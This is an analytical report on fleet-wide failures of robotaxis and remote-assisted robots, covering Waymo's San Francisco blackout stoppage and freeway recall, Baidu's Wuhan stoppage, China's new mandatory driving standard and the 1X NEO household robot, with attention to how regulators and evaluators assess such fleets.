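Staffing is harder to assess from outside. Waymo told Markey that it decides how many helpers it needs using data on requests by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. It treats the frequency of requests and the ratio of helpers to cars as trade secrets. In the invented example, those two numbers determine whether the queue grows, so nobody outside the company can work out how close it runs to its limit on a normal evening. After his inquiry, Markey wrote to the head of the federal road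 safety agency (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His staff had found no federal standards for remote assistance.

California has moved faster. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, required companies to have a phone line by July 2026 that lets emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds, and the Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that limit into new rules in April 2026. Local officials can also send electronic orders to clear an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported that the rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. But the 30-second limit covers calls from emergency crews, not requests from the cars, so a company could meet it by moving staff to the phones while its cars waited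 longer.

The department also requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", including whether several of a company's cars were immobilized together. Before this requirement, it learned of such events only through social media and the news, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But the definition covers only cars that someone must retrieve or drive away. More than 96% of the stops on December 20 ended without either, so they seem to fall outside the definition. Reports under the new rule would have included about 60 stops that day and missed some 1,500 others, many of which may have had the same cause.

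### Managers, software and emergency plans

Fortune reported that the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The timeline supports his view well. Signals had been going dark since noon, and by about 3 p.m. Waymo was calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Managers had hours to reduce the number of cars on the road or bring in more helpers before the surge at 5 p.m., and then took nearly another hour to suspend rides. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said regulators should set rules for how companies use remote help.

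Still, the software was part of the problem. Engineers wrote the rule that made the cars send confirmation checks and wait for answers, and managers decided how many people would answer. Either decision might have been harmless if the other had been different. Waymo later set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It also created a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information and reduces the checks they send.

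In its defense, Waymo says its cars recognized and handled the vast majority of dark signals, and that the update will keep similar outages from disrupting the fleet. It told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that a Waymo can usually recognize a dead signal and get across, but weaker evidence about how well the service worked, because the total could include cars that waited ten minutes for a remote helper's answer before crossing safely.

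Reducing requests is still the right kind of fix, as the invented example suggests, because it affects every car at once and needs no extra staff. But if someone marked a region as blacked out by mistake, or failed to mark one, every car there would act on the same wrong information. The cars also have to receive the marking over a network that may itself have failed.

San Francisco's agencies want fleet operators to prepare for emergencies in general, including earthquakes and communications failures. SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to require exercises with the city to test them. Waymo's update covers dark traffic signals, but in an earthquake the cars might also face blocked roads, evacuation routes and a damaged phone network.

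The next large disruption came on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered for fireworks and Waymos contributed to severe gridlock. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the overrides meant to let public safety staff move the cars had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, called the disruption an "early warning sign" and said that next time people could be trapped or firefighters hampered. But he opposed permanently keeping robotaxis away from big events, because people such as hospital technicians still have to get to work. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps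 in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

The July gridlock supports the city's argument that preparing for the last emergency is not enough. It doesn't show that the December repair failed, because crowds are a different problem from dark signals and some of the stranded cars had run out of battery.

### Could a test of one car have found the problem?

The obvious test, using one car at a time, would probably have missed this problem. If a tester drove one Waymo up to a dead signal on a closed road, the car would stop, send a confirmation check, get an answer within seconds and cross safely. Repeating the test a thousand times would give the same result, because each car would have the whole pool of helpers to itself.

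A more suspicious tester could have withheld the answer. The car would have sat at the junction, and after five minutes the tester would have known that a late reply could block a road. One car is enough to discover that, and the remedy might also apply to each car separately, such as a rule for how long to wait before pulling over. But the tester could not learn from one car how often replies would be late. That depends on the number of cars in the area, the share of unlit traffic lights at which they send checks, the time each check takes and the number of qualified people free to answer.

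With those figures, an evaluator could have found the danger by calculation, or by replaying a recorded day with all the signals in one district switched off. Watching the staff at work on a normal day, as TÜV SÜD's auditors did, would not have been enough. In November 2025, a month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that the audit had found its remote assistance program in line with the industry's best practice. The announcement doesn't mention a simulated surge in requests, so the finding could be correct without showing what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help from the same people at once.

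A small outage, even a real one, could have misled an evaluator. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in earlier, smaller outages, and in the invented fleet two requests an hour also cause no trouble. That evidence applies only while there are few enough cars and dark signals for the helpers to keep up. A company that doubles its fleet would need to repeat the test, even if the cars' software has not changed.

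## The Baidu robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of Tuesday, March 31, 2026, about 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, in central China. According to the most detailed press account, the cars stopped where they were as a safety measure after losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform. If this account is right, the fallback that blocked the roads needed no answer from anyone, whereas the cars in San Francisco had waited for answers from overloaded helpers. China has since issued a mandatory standard meant to make each car safe without remote help, which is an alternative to evaluating the whole fleet as one system.

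### Stopped on the ring roads

Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported a traffic police officer's statement, made in a video, that at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the stoppage seems to have affected roughly a tenth of them.

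Gioino (2026) wrote in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. The news site ifeng, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and described several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid a stationary robotaxi. Police reported no injuries. The car doors still opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some passengers were inside for nearly two hours.

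How quickly passengers got help depended partly on luck. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, according to an account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent in under half a minute, and got out. Another passenger pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The failure that stopped the cars had presumably also overloaded the phone lines, as in San Francisco.

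### What officials have said about the cause

The police preliminarily blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. That phrase could cover a crashed server, a broken network connection or a faulty software release, each of which would need a different repair. On April 2 an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating the root cause and would publish their findings. On September 5, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what set off the failure or what it had changed. The article repeats the bureau's promise but cites no published findings.

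The lost-connection explanation comes from ifeng's July article, which says that communication between the cars and the cloud platform broke down, triggering the cars' "minimal risk strategy", the procedure for bringing a car to a minimal risk condition. The article names no source for this. The explanation has some support from the customer service agent who answered the emergency call, who blamed a network fault, and from ifeng's August report, which refers to a failure of the cloud system. But the agent may have known little about the cause on such a chaotic evening.

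An unnamed industry source told the Chinese outlet The Paper that the cars had probably met an unexpected situation that set off a safety self-check. A lost connection could have done this, but so could many other faults. The same source said Waymo's cars had stopped in San Francisco under a minimal risk strategy, but Waymo says they were waiting for its helpers, so the comparison adds little support.

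If the central platform had failed completely, every Apollo Go car then driving in Wuhan should have stopped. The roughly 100 cars that stopped may have been all those on the road, or the failure may have affected only one group of servers or one part of the city. Baidu could settle this by publishing how many cars were driving at 8:57 p.m. and how many lost contact.

### From a lost connection to a blocked road

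If the press account is right, the stoppage probably unfolded roughly as follows:

1. A car in normal service exchanges regular messages with the cloud platform, and the messages stop arriving. The car cannot easily tell whether the platform, the mobile network or its own radio has failed.
2. The car's self-check registers the missing connection as a fault that rules out normal service.
3. The software starts its minimal risk strategy. It could drive on to a lay-by, pull over to the roadside or brake in its lane.
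4. The cars in Wuhan stopped in place. They then stayed there, presumably because restarting them needed either the missing connection or a person on the spot.

Stopping when contact is lost is a sensible precaution for one car on a quiet street. The operator can no longer redirect the car, talk to its passengers or order it to stop if something else goes wrong. A stationary car does less harm than one driving without contact, and other drivers can usually steer past it until a crew arrives.

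The same precaution, stopping when the connection is lost, becomes dangerous when many cars take it together. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 cars drive around the clock, each independently loses its connection once every 1,000 hours on average, and a crew needs half an hour to reach and move a stopped car. The fleet then averages one stop every ten hours, and a single crew is busy 5% of the time. If a shared server fails and stops all 100 cars, that crew needs 50 hours to clear them. Clearing them in two hours would take 25 crews, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

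Statistics for individual cars would hardly reveal the danger. In this invented fleet, a car stops about nine times a year because of its own faults, and one server failure a year raises the total to about ten. A regulator who looked only at stops per car would see a slightly less reliable vehicle, even though the server failure blocks roads across the city while the other stops barely disturb anyone.

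Losing the connection also removes some ways to recover the cars, because remote staff cannot send a suggested path to a disconnected car. Each car may need a visit from someone who has to get through the traffic jam the cars have caused.

Still, a test of one car could have revealed part of the problem in Wuhan. If a tester had cut the connection while a car was driving on an elevated ring road, the car would have stopped in its lane in front of fast traffic, where even one stationary car can cause a serious crash. A car's cameras and brakes still work without a connection, and if its driving software runs on board, it could continue to the next exit. The test would not have shown how often one fault disconnects a hundred cars, but that frequency would matter much less if each car could leave the road by itself.

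### The permit freeze and the return to Wuhan

Baidu's customer service confirmed on April 1 that Apollo Go had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. By late April, the national government had suspended new robotaxi licences and called for a review, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Gioino, citing Bloomberg, wrote that companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. Baidu's shares fell 3.9%, and its rivals' shares fell by less.

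These reports describe a freeze on growth, not an order to take existing cars off the road. The freeze also covered companies whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan. Including them makes sense if officials suspected that other fleets had the same weakness, since a company's clean record is little evidence of how its cars would behave in a server failure it has not yet had. The freeze would also have limited the number of cars that a second failure could strand, even if officials did not know the cause of the first.

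San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the authorisations were back in force by July 23, after a suspension of several months. In early August, users in Wuhan could again call Apollo Go cars in Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. FintecDaily described a cautious restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the busy centre. Riders in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car.

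On August 18, Baidu also updated the service's risk notice for passengers, which lists network faults, interrupted communication, hacking and power failures as known risks. Passengers accept these risks by ordering a ride. They now have more information than they did in March, but they can do nothing about a failing server, and drivers who come up behind a stopped robotaxi have not accepted these risks.

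### China's mandatory standard

On July 30, 2026, China issued its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, "Intelligent and connected vehicle—Safety requirements for automated driving system". It takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). ChinaAET's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026) reported that the final text appeared on the national standards platform at the end of August. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024.

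Officials began drafting the national safety standard for L3 and L4 automated driving systems in 2025, according to 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026). The industry ministry published a version for comment in February 2026, weeks before the Wuhan stoppage, so the stoppage did not prompt the work. The final draft followed in June.

Under that final draft, a Level 4 car must not depend on remote assistance to perform the driving task, and must still perform all of it while receiving assistance, according to 刘 (2026), in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批*. ifeng describes the rule more broadly, saying that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the onboard system must work out a reasonable response instead of leaving the problem to remote staff. The published standard also sets specific requirements for Level 4 remote assistance.

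The rule on remote help would not, by itself, have prevented the stoppage as ifeng describes it, because the cars in Wuhan did respond without remote help, by stopping where they were. The requirement on where a car stops is more relevant. According to the Xinhua reporter 唐 (2026), in *读懂自动驾驶系统安全新国标*, the minimal risk strategy of a Level 4 car must bring it to rest in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A Level 3 car must reach the side of the road, also without obstructing traffic. A car that loses its connection and halts in the middle lane of a ring road does not meet that requirement, even if it stopped without remote help.

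The standard also sets a general requirement that the system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Authorities will check compliance by reviewing how the manufacturer manages safety, auditing its safety case, and requiring independent tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards. The ministry will enforce the standard through type approval. 刘 reports that the criteria for whether two vehicles count as the same type include the driving software and the minimal risk strategy. A manufacturer therefore presumably cannot get a cautious fallback approved and then sell cars with a different one.

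Type approval applies to models as they come to market. Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan eleven months before the standard takes effect, and it is unclear whether cars already in service will have to meet it.

### Making each car safe without the centre

The standard suggests that a regulator can address the risk of a hundred cars losing their connection at once without evaluating the fleet as one system. The regulator can require every car to handle that loss safely, then cut the connection to one car and see what it does. It need not inspect the operator's servers or estimate how often they fail. The same test covers a crashed platform, a dead phone mast and an attack that blocks the signal, because in each case the car stops receiving messages. The result also does not depend on the size of the fleet.

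This argument is strong for failures in which the cars lose their connection. If the cars can reach safe places, such a failure causes many small inconveniences instead of one large emergency. An evaluation of Baidu's servers would have been harder to carry out and might have missed whatever fault occurred that night.

The argument is much weaker when the connection works but delivers faulty data or instructions. Apollo Go suspended service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily. If a server sends every car the same faulty map, no messages go missing, so no car has an obvious reason to start its fallback. Each car then drives by itself, as the standard demands, using the same wrong information. A forged instruction from an attacker could have the same effect. China's separate mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, listed in the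 online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), may catch some of these faults before they reach the cars, but the test that cuts the connection will not catch them.

The fallback also can't protect against a flaw in the shared driving software, because it is part of that software. If the fallback misjudges the width of a hard shoulder, every car that loses its connection on a narrow road may stop partly in the traffic lane. Independent tests might catch the error, but only if they include such a road.

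A fleet can also run out of safe places to stop. A lay-by that safely holds one car may not hold 15, and a hundred cars leaving an elevated road together could block the exits. Every car might still pass when tested alone, because the lay-by would be empty. To work out whether a district has enough safe places, evaluators need to know how many cars may be there at once. That number is a property of the fleet and changes whenever the company expands.

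Someone would still need to answer passengers' calls and collect stranded cars. Chinese authorities do regulate the operator for these tasks. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, issued in October 2026, require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. They also require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three with official approval. Even with approval, a company running 100 such cars would need at least 34 officers on duty. That is far more per car than Waymo has, though the jobs are not identical and Waymo runs a much larger commercial service. Such a rule addresses a staff shortage that no test of a single car could detect.

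## Waymo's construction-zone recall and California freeway ban, 2026

Waymo's freeway failures in 2026 came mainly from the driving software on board, whereas the failures in San Francisco and Wuhan involved helpers and servers outside the cars. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed, and every car that could use a freeway without a driver had the same defect. In June, Waymo sent all of them a fix over the air. In November, three cars drove into another closed work zone, and California barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

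### From Phoenix to Route 101

The first reported cases were in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11 and cars did the same five times on April 19. Waymo described these incidents in a filing to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal review body, restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them.

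On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into lanes under active construction. Waymo concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said the trouble started near where the lanes "were kind of all merging," The Washington Times (2026) reported.

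In Phoenix, the cars missed signs for planned closures, which a company could also mark on its maps. In the Bay Area, they passed between cones right in front of them. The April measures may have worked as intended without preventing the May mistake.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Riders in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami could no longer take freeway trips, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's Safety Board then reviewed the issue and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall. Waymo updated the cars between June 16 and June 29 and began to resume freeway driving on June 25. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides returned in late July.

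They lasted a little over three months. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In a traffic break, police cars hold back all the lanes behind them, usually to protect people or clear debris on the road ahead. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

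California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, and the order became public on November 17. It bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both rides and testing. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the company still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. As of November 18, the DMV had not said when it might decide whether to lift the restriction.

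### How a recall works when the repair is an update

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves an automated driving system before it goes on American roads. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and must repair it free of charge. The agency can also investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. In this case Waymo found the defect, decided which vehicles had it, wrote the repair and installed it. No car had to go to a garage, and Waymo had no owners or dealers to notify because it owns all the vehicles.

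The recall covers 3,871 units of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and the company said that 100% of them have the defect. When a recall is over a badly made part, the share is often much lower because some of the parts are fine.

Waymo's filing does not name any software versions. Waymo used its own records of each vehicle's capabilities and software to count the vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving. The filing's "production dates" run from March 17, 2022, to May 19, 2026, the day Waymo restricted freeway driving. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the filing whether a particular release contained the defect, or whether a recent update introduced the defect or it was years old.

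NHTSA checked little before the repair went out. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA asked Waymo to check the recall's description, send copies of any notices, and file eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. It did not ask for test results. In the letter, dated June 17, NHTSA described the remedy as still under development, but Waymo had started installing it the day before, according to the amended report of July 2 that NHTSA also published. The American system relies on the company's judgment and the threat of later enforcement, whereas international rules can require an authority to approve some updates before they go out.

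The update was meant to help the cars recognize work zones better, rank those zones above other freeway hazards, and slow down when they detect that they may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned construction zones and gave remote helpers more ways to assist a car that enters one. Part of the repair was therefore made outside the cars, although the recall legally concerned a piece of equipment in each car. In their November statements, neither Waymo nor the DMV explained which of these measures had failed on Route 101.

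Over-the-air repair is much faster than having owners bring their cars in. All of the cars capable of driverless operation had the new software within two weeks, while recalls of privately owned cars can take years because some owners never bring theirs in. Waymo had already removed the immediate danger on May 19, three weeks before it decided on a recall, by keeping the cars off freeways.

But installing an update everywhere does not prove that it works. The recall update had reached every car four months before the incursion on Route 101. The update could also have introduced a new error, such as slowing down in fast traffic because the software mistakes an open road for a work zone.

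### Earlier recalls and the Cruise suspension

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because a car that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had already repaired every affected car when it reported the defect. The report therefore served more as a public record of a past defect than as a warning, and anyone inspecting an affected car that day would have been examining the updated software.

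The repair changed how the software behaves at school buses, but a car might still pass one if a remote assistant gave it wrong information, as happened in the case the National Transportation Safety Board examined.

Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. As an interim measure, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had those changes before it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA. NHTSA required an amended report because Waymo had not yet described the final repair. The table compares the three recalls.

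| Reported | What a car might do | State of the fleet at the time of the report |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drive on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Every affected car already had the new software |
| May 2026 | Slow down without stopping for a flooded lane | Interim weather limits and new maps, final repair still to come |
| June 2026 | Enter a freeway work zone and drive through it at speed | No freeway rides, new software about to go out |

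In all three cases, Waymo changed how the whole fleet operated before or while it told the regulator about the defect. Acting this early is good for safety, but it means an evaluator who relies on recall reports will usually be studying software the cars no longer run.

Recalls of driverless software began on a much smaller scale. According to the California State Assembly, Pony.ai recalled three vehicles after errors switched off a car's driving system and it hit barriers, and NHTSA accepted the code fix the company had made straight after the crash.

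The closest precedent for California's freeway order involved a single car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after several incidents, including a crash with a fire truck. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars because it could make a car pull over after a crash when the car should have stayed still. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

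The DMV gave two kinds of reason for suspending Cruise. It said the cars were dangerous, which an update could address, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason concerned the company's conduct, so it would have applied even if the software had been sound.

### From four cars to every freeway in California

Four cars were involved in the November incidents, while Waymo's June recall had covered nearly 3,900 nationwide. California could act on all the cars in the state at once because the permit belongs to the company. Removing only those four cars would have achieved little if the others would have behaved the same way at the same closures. When a human driver ignores a closure, the state can suspend just that driver's license, because the mistake is little evidence about how anyone else drives.

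The dates of the incursions support treating the cars together. Waymo's filing and the DMV's statement describe 16 incursions on four dates: one on April 11, five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 5. If 16 independent errors fell at random over 100 days, each of the 120 possible pairs would have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a date, so about one pair would do so on average. In fact, 34 pairs did. The cars evidently shared a cause, most likely the same software meeting the same closures.

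Three cars entering the same closure on Route 101 are strong evidence that a fourth would have followed, but they are closer to one observation than to three as evidence of how the fleet handles other closures. A regulator who counted each car separately would overstate how much they had learned about freeways in general.

Waymo's cars are also less uniform than the phrase "shared software" suggests, and each difference weakens the inference from one car to the rest:

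* **Place.** The reported incursions in California were in the Bay Area, but the order also covers Los Angeles and the rest of the state. Layouts of cones and signs vary from site to site. Since the cars had also entered work zones in Phoenix, however, the problem was probably not peculiar to Bay Area roads.
* **Version.** The seven cars that erred in May ran software that Waymo replaced in June. Their mistakes are therefore weak evidence about the software of November, which may have gone through several more releases.
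* **Hardware.** The June recall concerned the fifth-generation system. Waymo's permit also covers a newer vehicle called the Ojai, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, and California's other robotaxi regulator approved the company's updated passenger safety plan for it in August (CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)). An Ojai might see cones better or worse than the older cars, but the order covers all driverless vehicles on the permits.

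The difference in versions strengthens the case for acting against the company. In April and again in June, Waymo identified a problem, made changes and returned to freeways, and each time its cars entered work zones again. These repeated failures are evidence of how well Waymo tests its repairs, whichever version the cars ran in November. The DMV relied on this history. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for similar ones in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

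An order that covers too few cars is also more dangerous than one that covers too many. A defective car left out of the order may hit a construction worker, while passengers of cars that would have handled every closure correctly take slower trips on surface streets if the order includes them. This difference justifies a broad restriction on limited evidence for a while, though less so as the weeks pass and Waymo can show which cars are affected.

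The DMV did not extend the same reasoning to other roads. Waymo's cars also encounter cones on city streets, where they may still carry passengers and presumably run much of the same software. Lower speeds are a good reason to treat those streets differently, since a car that enters a work zone at 25 miles per hour has more time to stop and does less damage than one at 65. But limiting the ban to freeways is a judgment about likely harm, and nobody has shown that the defect is absent on city streets.

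### Waymo's reply

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said those on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. According to Potter, the company also claims that, overall, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

If "isolated" means rare, Waymo has a case. Its service provides more than half a million trips a week, most of which go nowhere near a freeway work zone. The June update may also have helped. Waymo reported 13 incursions in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, while the DMV's statement mentions three in the 14 weeks after public freeway rides resumed. The comparison is rough because freeway mileage may have changed between the two periods and there may have been other incursions. But "isolated" hardly describes the incidents if it means unrelated, since three cars made the same mistake at the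 same closure.

The crash statistics matter for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all. They are much less useful for judging a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway work zone, and that human drivers have the same rate of serious crashes everywhere. Suppose also that Waymo's rate is 5% of the human rate on ordinary roads but 100 times the human rate in work zones. Its overall rate, as a share of the human one, would be:

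$$0.9999 \times 0.05 + 0.0001 \times 100 \approx 0.06$$

Waymo could then still report 94% fewer serious crashes, even though its cars would be extremely dangerous to people working in those zones. The numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that the real risk is that high, but if it were, the average over all miles would barely change. The lack of collisions on Route 101 is somewhat reassuring, but three cars passing through one site without hitting anyone is consistent with a wide range of risks.

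Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, which is the strongest sign that it did not regard the incidents as purely local. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and it knows better than any regulator what its cars in Miami have in common with those in Burlingame. It may also have wanted to reassure officials elsewhere, so the pause does not prove that Waymo thought its cars there were unsafe.

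### What California's permit rules cover

Under the rules California adopted in April 2026 (California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*), a company must certify that it will update its driving system when safety requires it and whenever traffic law changes, and that it has a process for keeping maps current. If someone else owns the car, the company must not let it drive itself on public roads until the car has the available updates that the company has fully validated and released.

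Companies must apply for approval before making certain changes, such as:

* using a new type of road or a new area
* raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
* adding a new vehicle model
* operating on different days or at different hours
* removing a condition, such as a weather limit, from the permit

The list does not include new driving software as such. Waymo would need permission to run its cars for an extra hour each night, but apparently not to replace the software that decides whether a row of cones closes a lane. The omission is defensible because requiring approval for every release would slow urgent repairs. But it means the state approves the conditions in which the cars operate and leaves most decisions about their software to Waymo.

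The company must describe that process in its safety case, which must cover the software, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may have outside experts review the safety case, and it can also demand the software version number of a car involved in an incident. The DMV could use the version number for each incursion to check whether they all happened on the same release. The public statements about Route 101 do not include those numbers.

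The rules cover more than the qualifications and training of remote staff. A company must continuously monitor the link between its cars and staff, have a backup network, and explain what the cars will do if the link fails and who will respond when a car stops. It must also tell the DMV about changes to its remote assistants or remote drivers within ten business days. The permit therefore covers the control room as well as the cars, although the company itself certifies that it meets most of these requirements.

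Other provisions apply directly to a fleet. When an emergency official orders an area cleared, the company has two minutes to relay the order to its cars. The DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area, restrict the roads, hours or weather in which they drive, or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a restriction but can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did in November. The company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

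The DMV can also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall, but this power covers only the recalled cars. Because every car had received the June update, the power was presumably of little use by November. A finding of imminent hazard let the department act without waiting for Waymo or NHTSA to define a new defect.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The rules do not specify how many closures the cars must pass, or how often they may fail. Until the restriction is lifted, Waymo cannot send driverless cars onto California's freeways, so much of its road evidence will have to come from cars with a specialist at the wheel. Whenever the specialist takes over near cones, Waymo's engineers will have to work out what the car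 would have done otherwise, and the DMV will have to decide whether to accept their conclusion.

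## A household robot that a remote worker can operate: the 1X NEO

NEO is a humanoid household robot made by the California company 1X. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and does simple chores with its own software. For chores the software cannot do, an owner can book a 1X employee to operate the robot over the internet. The employee moves NEO's arms directly, whereas Waymo's remote helpers mostly advise a car that drives itself. Control of the same robot therefore switches between software and a person, sometimes during a single load of laundry. If evaluators could certify such a robot once for every possible controller, they would have much less reason to examine the staff and servers behind it.

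### Orders, deliveries and demonstrations

1X opened orders for NEO on October 28, 2025. Customers could pay $20,000 for delivery in 2026 or $499 a month for a later start. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich wrote in *NEO Home Robot* (2025) that deliveries would begin mainly in the United States, with other markets following from 2027. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (April 2026), customers reserved a full year's production of 10,000 robots in five days, and the robots then leaving the factory were going first to 1X staff, who test them at home.

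In *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, published on November 3, 2026, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and noted the chief executive's promise that it would reach homes that year. Most evidence about the robot therefore still comes from 1X's descriptions and demonstrations.

It is unclear how much NEO does by itself. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default, but OODA Loop reported that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. The functions promised for the first day were opening doors for guests, fetching things and turning off lights. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimated that the robot probably couldn't do any task longer than 30 seconds alone, though newer software may have improved on that.

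In July 2026, 1X released a video of new hands that could screw in a light bulb and pick grapes. Some of the movements in the video were programmed in advance or controlled remotely, according to a Wired interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands still needed reliable autonomy before NEO could handle everyday chores. A video of NEO picking a grape shows what the hand can do, but it is evidence of what the robot's policy can do only if the policy was controlling the hand.

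### What runs on the robot

1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes NEO's policy, Redwood, which takes in camera images and joint positions and forces, and produces commands for the arms, hands, legs and pelvis together. It ran about five times a second on the robot's own graphics processor, so that NEO could work in a basement or a house with poor internet. At its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, NEO covers about 28 centimetres between outputs. Faster control software presumably handles balance in between.

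In that 2025 version, a language model on a remote server worked out the goal of each spoken request, and a second program, also off the robot, turned that goal into a list of numbers for Redwood. A robot that lost its connection could finish fetching a bottle but could not take a new spoken order. The current product page lists a built-in language model, and NEO now has a much more powerful computer on board, so 1X may have moved this processing onto the robot.

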